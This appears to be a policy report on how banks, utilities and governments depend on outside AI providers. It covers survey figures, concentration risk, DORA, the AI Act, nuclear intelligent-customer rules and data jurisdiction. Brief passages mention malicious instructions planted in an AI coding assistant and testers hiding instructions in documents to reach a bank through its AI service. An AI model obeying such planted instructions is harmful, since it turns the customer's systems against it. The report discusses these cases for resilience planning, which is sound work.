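Most customers lost little when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, because they had used it for only three days. Losing a model they had built into their work over two years could do far more harm. The harm would also depend on what the model does, since organisations that report "using AI" may use it for anything from editing letters to opening valves.

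### Advice, monitoring and control

In an advisory use, a person reads the model's answer and decides what to do. A planner at a power company might ask a model to summarise objections to a new transmission line, and would work more slowly without it. A wrong answer is usually more dangerous than no answer, because the planner may accept it. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military. The review found that people's oversight got worse once an automated system gave them an answer.

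In security monitoring, the model influences which events people look at. If the water utility's alert sorting fails, for example, the pumps keep running, but the team may not notice an intruder until the damage is done.

In direct control, software sends commands to equipment or moves money without a person approving each step. A fault can then cause harm before anyone sees it, so the operator needs a way to stop the software and take over by hand.

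Time pressure can give an AI tool's advice almost the same effect as control. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the US military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran. If an officer has only seconds to approve a target, they have little chance to question the tool's output, even though it is formally only advice.

### What British financial firms report

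The most detailed figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, have surveyed the UK industry four times since 2019. The Bank published the third survey as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), with replies from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. It published the fourth under the same title on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied to the fourth survey and 105 of them completed it in full.

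| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of highly material systems | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest providers | 73% of named cloud providers | 79% of cloud and computing relationships |
| Newer types of model | Foundation models: 17% of uses | Generative AI: 56% of systems |

The regulators warn against direct comparison, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. Even so, the figures for highly material systems are striking. A system is highly material if the firm judges that it has a large impact, for example on its customers, important decisions or solvency. In 2024, firms gave this rating to third-party systems about as often as to their own. The 2026 figures imply a clear difference:

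(0.53 ÷ 0.39) ÷ (0.47 ÷ 0.61) ≈ 1.8

Firms were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to give a rating of highly material to a third-party system as to one they had built themselves. If this reflects a real change and not just a different group of respondents, these firms now rely on outside suppliers for more important work than before.

The third-party share probably understates dependence on hosted models. In 2024, the regulators counted a system as third-party if an outside company did most of its development or deployment. A bank that wrote its own application but sent every request to a hosted model could reasonably have counted that application as in-house.

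### What concentration figures measure

In 2024, the regulators asked each firm to list its three main providers of cloud services, models and data. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of answers in that category, up from 18% in 2022. The share for the top three data providers rose from 25% to 33%, while the share for the top three cloud providers fell slightly to 73%.

These percentages are based on counts of mentions, so a bank that runs one minor tool on a provider's cloud counts as much as one that runs its whole business there. They also don't show whether a firm has an alternative. If 100 banks each name the same three cloud companies, the top three have a 100% share, even though every bank has two other suppliers if one fails. If each bank instead names only one company, split evenly among ten, the top three have a 30% share, but no bank has a second supplier. Concentration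 figures are therefore better evidence of how many firms one failure could affect than of whether any single firm could switch.

The Bank of England is concerned about failures that affect many firms. In an April 2026 letter, it described work by its AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies, on concentration risks, including those among model providers. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concludes that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. These advances also connect financial firms more closely, because the firms share technologies and providers.

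Evidence about finance elsewhere is less specific. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as "rapidly becoming a central, structural component" of finance worldwide. That description could also fit a bank that builds and hosts its own models, so it does not show that finance depends on outside AI.

### How much the software may decide

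Of the 105 firms that completed the 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. The same share used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but this is not evidence that nothing has changed. The 2024 figure was the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A bank with one autonomous agent among 200 systems would count fully towards the 2026 figure but barely affect the 2024 one.

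Firms are especially cautious about letting AI agents handle money. For each of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or starting payments, no more than 9% of firms used agents or expected to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

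Human approval of each trade gives only partial protection. 凤凰网 describes how a faulty update from one supplier could make trading systems at several firms miscalculate risk at the same time. Traders would still make their own decisions, but they would all be using the same wrong numbers. The article also cites a simulation by the Wharton business school in which trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by reacting to one another. A bank that tested only its own program might not detect this.

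### What firms mean by understanding their AI

In 2024, the regulators asked firms to describe how well they understood the AI in their operations, whether built in-house or bought. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the gap mostly to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own. Its report does not define either level of understanding.

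Firms can plausibly claim to understand some kinds of AI completely. The most common type in 2024, with 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. Banks can explain such a model's output with Shapley values, a method that 64% of AI-using firms reported using. Suppose a lending model gives an average applicant a score of 50. For one applicant, knowing only income raises the score to 70, knowing only debts lowers it to 40, and knowing both gives 55. Income adds 20 points if considered before debts and 15 if considered after, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. By the same method, the value for debts is −12.5. The two values add up to 5, the number of points by which this applicant's score exceeds the average applicant's.

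The method works well when a model has a few meaningful inputs. The water utility's prompt contains thousands of words, many of which matter only in combination, so the duty officer would learn very little from a separate score for each word. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, made up only 17% of uses in 2024. Many of the 34% may therefore have been thinking of older, simpler models.

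In 2026, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' safety assurances, according to 凤凰网. The 24% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 34%, because the earlier question also covered in-house systems. The reliance on assurances is a concern because none of the three breached providers in the Dragos study knew about the theft until Dragos told them, so even an honest assurance from them would have been wrong.

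DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported each of three practical checks: continuous monitoring, tests for data leaks and periodic reviews. A bank that checks its fraud model against confirmed frauds every week may have more control over it than one that claims to understand its model but never tests it.

### Power, water, transport and government

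Evidence about other sectors consists mostly of examples. In energy, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Department of Energy report saying the sector has long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. Companies use AI to predict when grid equipment needs maintenance and to detect unusual events. Generative AI extends these uses to grid planning, permits, operations and security. The department's researchers warned that generative models can give different answers to the same question, which is a nuisance in planning but could be dangerous in grid control.

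These examples do not show how many power companies use AI for each purpose or how much of it comes from outside the company. The heading "AI in energy" covers both models that a company trained on its own sensor data and runs in its own control room, and hosted language models, which create a very different kind of dependence.

US government agencies use AI mainly to advise staff and analyse data. The Food and Drug Administration uses it to review drug applications, the Department of Transportation to predict flight delays, and Customs and Border Protection to study patterns in border crossings. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week.

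Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, since an employee may use a chatbot every day and manage well without it. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude before it told staff to identify dependencies. An agency can therefore know how many employees use a tool without knowing which services would fail without it.

Attackers' use of AI may push operators towards more outside AI for security monitoring. In November, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which describes attackers using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Its 18 recommendations to the US government include enabling AI-based defences for operational technology. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, which can identify problems that operators share but can't show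 how many operators have them.

### The Carnegie study of two-way dependence

After a year of research, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than operators can make it safe. The study, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, collects established practices for reducing the risks of new technology and applies them to AI in critical infrastructure. In January 2024, the three had warned about the concentration of essential services in a few large cloud companies.

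They say AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Each connection probably looked useful and harmless at the time, and the utilities discovered the combined risk only after it had become impractical to remove the connections.

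Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a faulty model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with an electricity or water utility, where a faulty control system could cut off the supply. The contrast illustrates well why direct control matters, but the difference depends more on how the AI is used than on the sector. A bank whose payment system failed could leave thousands of people unable to buy food. The hypothetical water utility could lose its model for a week and still supply water, because the model can't control the pumps.

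They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. The colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence on whether experienced staff lose skills, but an operator that no longer employs such staff has nobody left to practise those skills.

AI also depends on critical infrastructure, because it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A power company might use a hosted model to diagnose faults on the grid that supplies the model's data centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. If a blackout lasted twelve hours and the data centre had fuel for eight, the company could lose the model for the last four hours of the repair.

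Large providers can reduce this risk by sending requests to a data centre in another region. The customer's own connection may then be the weaker point, since a storm that brings down power lines can also cut the cables beside them. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that traffic from scattered data centres passes through a few exchange points. It also warns that losing 0.1% of data packets can stall AI clusters, but this figure applies to training new models, and a customer would not notice a stall in training on the day it happened.

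Two-way dependence makes average availability a poor guide to availability in an emergency. Suppose a model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and that 2% of a utility's emergencies also cut its connection to the model. The chance of having no model in an emergency is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

That is five times the average rate. The 2% is an assumption, but a utility could estimate its own figure by checking how often its internet connection failed during past emergencies.

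Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to US federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, but consider them relevant to other countries too. They urge operators to adopt the measures now, before AI is built so deeply into infrastructure that correcting mistakes becomes too expensive. Williamson's theory supports acting early, because a buyer loses bargaining power as it invests in one supplier. Pendleton and colleagues also argue that the current boom in AI investment can bear the cost of making systems more resilient.

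Models change so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date. This is a stronger argument against rules about particular models than against preparing for their loss. In *From Code to Concrete*, an earlier article, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems behind AI so that one failure does not spread. Such tests remain useful whichever model an operator buys. Kolasky has some commercial interest in the subject, having worked as a senior executive at Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk services.

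### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US president designate AI a critical infrastructure sector. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The designation would let the government appoint a lead agency, define which companies belong to the sector, organise threat information sharing and develop security standards. The group also wants Congress to give the government power to set minimum security requirements.

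CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector, which the group applies to AI.

| Test | For designation | Against designation |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts serve a common function | Developers, data centres, chip makers and delivery platforms together provide AI | Many of these parts also serve other purposes, and information technology and communications are already separate sectors |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Government, finance and energy use AI, and many applications share a few models | Most of the evidence measures use, not harm when the service stops |
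| Existing arrangements leave a gap | AI companies have no sector-wide system for coordination | Commerce, the Treasury and other agencies already have roles in AI policy |
| Coordination would help | No company can defend against shared weaknesses alone | Agencies may compete for leadership |

Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Iran struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. It also cites a warning from the standards institute NIST about an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and may all fail together.

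The claim that disruption would be debilitating is harder to support. Several of the paper's adoption figures date from 2024 or earlier, and many are for tools that save employees time. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 caused little known harm. This is weak evidence, however, because customers could still use older models. A simultaneous failure of every leading model would be a better test, but that has not happened.

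SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could cause bureaucratic difficulties. CISA is well placed for the role, but AI may create coordination problems that the agency has not faced before. Important technologies are also not designated automatically. In 2023, a commission unsuccessfully recommended designating space systems, while acknowledging that existing federal rules already covered part of that field.

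Supporters reply that the alternative is to trust AI companies to protect themselves. In ARI's announcement, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice argues that companies' voluntary measures should not be the only protection. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that data centre interruptions could put vital national functions at risk, and calls continuous access to computing a national security priority.

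These are good reasons to protect data centres and share warnings about attacks. Designation could make the water utility's model less likely to go offline or fall into an attacker's hands, but it would not by itself let the utility examine the model, challenge a refusal or move to another provider. A European customer might also worry about closer ties between US providers and the US government, which was the source of the June shutdown.

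### The rush to patch flaws that AI finds

Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Anthropic's Mythos model is finding decade-old software flaws and writing exploits faster than organisations usually install patches. This leaves hospitals, utilities and others rushing to patch their systems, with less time to test the updates. A faulty update can stop a system even without an attack.

Even an organisation that bans every AI model, and so depends on no AI provider, could have to install an urgent update because someone else's model found a flaw in its software. If a water utility waits two weeks to test the update, an attacker may use the flaw first, but installing it immediately may break the utility's own monitoring. Testing updates for a few hours on a spare machine would reduce both risks.

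### What surveys miss

The reported share of companies that have adopted AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2025 MIT study in which 80% of companies had explored general AI tools such as ChatGPT and 40% had deployed them. While 60% had evaluated a more specialised business tool, only 5% had put one into full use.

Respondents also can't report AI they don't know about. In the 2024 survey, financial firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most. The water utility would probably report only its alert sorter. It could miss three other AI systems, because its email filter, billing software and pump manufacturer's maintenance service might each contain a model, perhaps from the same provider.

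Software tools can also carry a weakness into many organisations. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error prevented them from running. A company listing its major AI systems might have overlooked a plug-in that its programmers had installed.

Firms may also present themselves favourably. The Bank of England and the FCA publish only anonymous totals, but they supervise the firms that answer, so those firms have a reason to report good policies. This pressure evidently has limits, since three quarters of the firms did not claim a deep understanding of their third-party systems.

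Surveys could measure dependence more directly if they covered each important service instead of each AI system. A regulator could ask how long a service would run normally if its outside AI stopped now, and when staff last did the AI's work themselves. The water utility would answer that its pumps would run indefinitely but unread alerts would start to pile up the same night, and that its team last read every alert themselves two years ago.

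## What laws and contracts provide: audit, exit and data location

European banks already have to plan for the loss of an outside supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms buy technology. It covers digital services supplied on an ongoing basis, which is broad enough to include a hosted model. DORA does not cover the water utility, but it sets out in unusual detail what regulators think a customer needs to stay in control.

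### What a bank can demand

Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties, whoever does the work. Before it signs a contract, it must assess whether the service supports a critical or important function, how easily it could replace the supplier, and whether it already depends on the same company for other things. It must also keep a register of all its technology contracts.

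Article 30 requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The provider cannot limit these rights through another contract or an internal policy.

A bank could use its audit rights under Article 30 of DORA to read a model provider's change records or find out which employees had opened its stored prompts. It is much less clear whether the bank could examine the model itself. Article 30 does not mention a model's parameters, and it lets the two sides agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. Since one model serves many clients, a provider could raise this objection to almost any request for deep access. DORA also requires the bank to check that its auditors have the skills for technically complex services, and few auditors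 can study a model's internals.

Audit rights can also conflict with other laws. EIOPA's *DORA 134* records a November 2024 question to the EU's financial regulators. The questioner argued that telecoms operators cannot agree to audit rights because Finnish law forbids them to open their data to customers. The regulators rejected the question. A model provider might make a similar argument, because its logs contain other customers' prompts.

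The right to leave is easier to apply. Article 28 requires contracts to let the bank terminate if the bank's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes at the provider. A bank could use this right when a model changes without notice, provided it runs regular tests that would detect the change. The bank must also be able to leave if there is evidence that the provider protects data poorly. Someone's use of a planted password would be good evidence of this.

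Banks must have a documented exit plan that they have "sufficiently tested" and can carry out without disrupting their business or giving clients a worse service. The provider must keep providing the service during a transition period while the bank moves the function to another company or brings it in-house.

A bank that leaves a hosted model can take its prompts, saved answers and test cases, but not the model. Its exit test therefore has to show that a different model does the job well enough, not just that its files transferred successfully. The transition period does not protect the bank if the law forbids the provider to continue, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

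DORA's other contract terms also fit hosted models unevenly:

| What the contract must include | How it works for a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Precise performance targets | Easy to write for availability and speed; the bank has to devise its own targets for correct answers and refusals |
| Notice of anything that might materially affect the service | Should cover the retirement of a model; a provider may not consider a filter update material |
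| Advance notice of new places of storage or processing | Works well if the contract also covers the provider's subcontractors |
| Help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance | Covers incidents related to the provider's service; a bank investigating some other break-in could still meet refusals |
| Cooperation with the bank's simulated attacks | Lets testers try to reach the bank through its AI service, for example with instructions hidden in a document |

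The limit on incident help matters because in July Hugging Face needed its provider's cooperation to deal with a break-in unrelated to that provider's service. A bank whose contract had every term DORA requires could have met the same refusals.

### Who oversees the providers

DORA also lets the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities designate critical technology providers and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its clients are, and how hard the provider would be to replace. They also count banks that depend on the provider through another supplier. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began by collecting the contract registers that financial firms keep.

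In November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

The list includes no dedicated AI developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on 3 December that it includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris the day before indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026)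 gives a similar account of the conference.

The authorities may already be able to oversee some models. Google, for example, sells its models through Google Cloud, so the authorities could examine that service if banks use it for critical functions. A company that is not on the list can apply to join it. The authorities then have six months to decide, so an AI developer that applied now would have an answer by June 2027.

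The overseer can demand documents from a designated company, inspect it and recommend changes, for example to security updates, subcontracting or terms that create a single point of failure. It can only recommend these changes, although it can impose financial penalties in some circumstances. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of a provider. If a bank has no tested substitute, this would cause the interruption that DORA is supposed to prevent.

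Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies, even though the DORA list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Banks may keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. This gives regulators a local company to deal with, but the subsidiary cannot retrain a model that its parent built outside the EU.

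The UK has a similar regime with stronger powers. The Treasury designates critical third parties, and the financial regulators can then set binding rules for them, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. Oversight began on 13 July 2026.

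According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, regulators can require these companies to test how they would cope with serious disruptions, assess themselves, accept reviews by outside experts, and report incidents to regulators and affected firms. The reporting duty would be especially useful for AI services, since Together AI disclosed its leak more than four months after the thefts.

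In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list covered cloud companies but no dedicated AI developer. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the list as the start of a rolling programme of designations.

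A water utility that shares a provider with large banks may benefit indirectly, since better security protects every customer. Under DORA, overseers must also try to minimise disruption to a provider's customers outside finance. But the utility cannot see what an inspection found or ask the overseer to investigate a misfiled alert.

### Rules for power and water companies

The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, transport, drinking water and other essential services to manage the risks from their suppliers, including weaknesses specific to each direct supplier. Unlike DORA, it does not list the terms that supplier contracts must include, so a utility has to manage the risk but may lack the bargaining power to do so.

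The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more specific duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

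From that date, the developer of such a system will have to document its accuracy and limits, make it record events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The operator will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it presents a serious risk. A developer that builds the system on another company's model will need a written agreement with that company to get the information and technical access it needs.

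These duties would help an operator see what a system does and stop it, but they probably will not cover the utility's alert sorter. According to an explanatory recital in the Act as adopted, safety components include systems that monitor water pressure but not components used solely for cybersecurity. The utility could therefore expect documentation and logs for an AI pressure monitor, but not for the alert sorter, even though it determines whether anyone is woken when an intruder reaches the pump workstation.

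Since August 2025, the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have required developers to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and cannot do. The seller of the utility's application would receive this information, but the utility would have to ask the seller for it.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers a much wider range of industrial uses, but it is only advice. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether it suits the plant, set up ways to govern and test it, and build in human oversight and failsafes. Its firmest recommendation is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

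CISA also advises operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they buy AI. In a made-up example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, it decides that false alarms must be rare and that collecting the data may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. It can then use these limits to reject a poor product.

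To preserve manual skills, the guidance suggests that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. An engineer can touch a pump that the AI has rated as healthy, but the duty officer can check an archived alert only by reading it.

### Audits for governments and the public

Outside audits of AI companies are becoming more common, but most do not serve business customers. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

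These audits serve the US government, which wants assurance about powerful models, and the companies, which want to show that their controls work. Customers may benefit if an auditor finds a serious weakness and the company fixes it. But customers are not parties to the commitments, so they cannot enforce them or choose the auditor's questions.

ChatGPT also faces compulsory independent audits in Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The resulting duties cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, but an application that sends security alerts to OpenAI's programming interface is a different service.

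### The nuclear industry's intelligent customer

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) instead regulates the customer's own competence. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out what inspectors should expect from companies licensed to run nuclear sites. An intelligent customer must be able to understand where and when it needs work done, specify the work and set suitable standards for it. It must then supervise the work and be able to judge whether to accept the result.

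The licensee cannot delegate responsibility for safety to a contractor. The guide cites accidents to which decisions about contractors contributed directly, including the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. It sets out seven principles, most of which could apply to the water utility's model.

| What ONR expects of a nuclear licensee | What this could mean for the water utility |
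|---|---|
| Keep enough expertise in the organisation to control safety at all times | Somebody who can read alerts without the model is always on duty or on call |
| Remain accountable for all contracted work | The utility answers for a missed alert, whatever the model did |
| Have a policy on what to buy and what to do in-house | The board decides which kinds of alert an outside model may archive |
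| Keep intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that may affect safety | A named person can write the sorting rules and judge the results |
| Hire only competent contractors with adequate resources | The team tests the model on old alerts before relying on it |
| Make sure contractors' staff understand the safety significance of their work | The seller's engineers learn what a missed alert could lead to |
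| Check in practice that the work meets the required standard | The team regularly reads a sample of archived alerts |

If contractors write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the licensee has to understand its limits, challenge it and present its main arguments to the regulator. But ONR accepts that the licensee may lack the knowledge to do the detailed analysis itself. By the same reasoning, the utility needs staff who know what a dangerous alert looks like and can tell when the model has missed one, but they do not need to be able to interpret the model's parameters.

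Even a small team has time to check a sample. Suppose 2% of the archived alerts should have gone to a person. If the team reads 50 random alerts from the archive each week, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one mistake in a week, and a 98% chance over four weeks. At a minute per alert, this takes less than an hour a week, and it also gives the staff practice. However, it would rarely catch a single disastrous mistake in a year of otherwise good work.

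ONR also expects a licensee to identify where it depends on one specialised contractor, justify that choice and explain what it would do if the contract ended. Where only one member of the licensee's staff can fill an intelligent customer role, ONR expects contingency plans. The utility does not meet the first expectation because it has no contract with a second model provider, and with a team of three, it may well not meet the second.

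A separate inspection guide from ONR adds that qualified staff need enough time to oversee work as well as to do their own. Organisations that buy AI to save staff time can easily neglect this. If the utility's managers cut the team from three to two because the model sorts most alerts, the remaining staff may not have time to check the model's work.

AI providers differ from nuclear contractors in how the customer can check their work. A utility can ask a contractor which method, data and assumptions it used, and an engineer can defend each choice. The utility cannot question a model in this way, so it has to rely much more on testing the model's results. A contractor's competence tends to change slowly, but a provider can replace a model overnight, so the utility has to repeat its tests for as long as it uses the service.

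A nuclear licensee also negotiates from a stronger position, because its suppliers know it cannot legally accept their work without the documents its licence requires. The water utility has no such regulatory backing when it asks a model provider for change records.

### Where data is stored, and who can demand it

If a European utility buys a service that stores its prompts in Frankfurt, laws other than those of Germany and the EU may still apply to them. The provider may process the prompts in another country, its staff abroad may be able to read them, and its home government may be able to order their disclosure.

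The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid legal demand to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad. US officials usually need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of communications, and in some cases the provider can ask a court to cancel the demand because it conflicts with foreign law.

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. His answer confirms that storing data in Europe with an American company does not rule out disclosure to the US, though it is not evidence that such disclosure is common.

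The EU, like the United States, claims such powers. Its e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order certain service providers to produce data wherever they store it, usually within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A customer that chooses a European provider therefore avoids some foreign demands, but its data can still be subject to legal demands.

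Private lawsuits can also affect a customer's data. On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered ChatGPT users and many business customers of OpenAI's programming interface, but not those with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September.

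If the water utility had been one of those business customers, OpenAI would have kept answers about its alerts well beyond the normal 30 days because of a dispute that did not involve the utility. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Zero-retention customers were protected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. That protection depends on the provider keeping its promise, and some providers' no-retention settings have failed.

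### What encryption adds

Encryption can limit what a provider is able to disclose. If only the customer holds the key to its stored prompts, a court that orders the provider to hand them over will receive unreadable data. The customer could also make every stored copy useless by destroying the key.

Products with similar names offer very different protection. Under many "customer-managed key" schemes, the customer can replace or revoke the key, but it stays in the provider's cloud, where the provider's software uses it to decrypt data. A legal order might therefore still force the provider to hand over readable data. With an external key store, the key stays on equipment controlled by the customer or another company, which records each request to use the key.

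Even with an external key, the service has to decrypt each prompt before it can answer, so the key does not hide the prompt while the model is working on it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data at this point by running the model in a sealed area of the processor. The customer's key store releases the key only after receiving proof that the area contains approved software. The company that owns the machine should be unable to read the prompt, even if an official orders it to. If the company added prompt-copying software to the sealed area, the proof would change and the key store would withhold the key.

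Sealed processing works only if somebody trustworthy has examined the approved software and all the relevant parts of the service run inside the sealed area. The attack on NEAR AI's confidential service shows why a customer has to check both. Sealed processing can also conflict with a provider's efforts to detect misuse, because the provider's staff cannot read the prompts.

Encryption also does not keep a service available. A provider can withdraw a model even if it has never been able to read the customer's prompts, and a customer that loses its own encryption key may permanently lose its records.

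### European sovereignty rules

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers both foreign access to data and exit from a provider. It requires cloud providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would break EU or national law. A US order could therefore require an American provider to disclose a file that it has a European duty to protect. The Act gives the provider a reason to resist the order but cannot cancel it.

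The Data Act also makes it easier to change cloud services. A contract may not require more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that meeting the 30-day limit is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. These rules could help the utility recover its stored prompts and settings, but they do not entitle it to a copy of the provider's model.

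Some public bodies also ask who owns the provider. France's SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive data requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. These limits make it harder for a foreign government to pressure the provider through its owners.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for its own purchases, rates services in eight areas, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, technology, and control over data and AI. Separate ratings are useful because a service can do well in one area and badly in another. A European company that resells an American model from a data centre in Paris might score well on data location, but its customers would still lose the model if the US government ordered the developer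 to withdraw it.

The utility should therefore decide which risk it wants to reduce before it pays more for a "sovereign" service. European ownership mainly reduces exposure to foreign legal demands. It does not help the utility find out why the model archived an alert, and it protects the utility's access to the model only if the provider can keep running it without the developer's permission.

### What a small customer can use

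A large bank can ask for a special contract, and its regulator may require one. The water utility is more likely to get standard terms, which cover how the service can be stopped in more detail than how it works.

In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms allowed either side to end the agreement without giving a reason, but Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice. Its policy on old models promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model, which may be enough time to test a replacement on old alerts. The promise did not cover changes to the filters around a model, which can stop an application just as effectively.

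The utility may have a right to an audit without knowing it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, a company that processes personal data for a customer must let the customer audit that processing. This right probably applies to the utility because its alerts contain employees' names and login details. The right covers the protection of personal data, not the quality of the model's answers. Providers usually offer a report from an auditor they have chosen, such as a SOC 2 report on security controls, before they consider letting a customer inspect anything.

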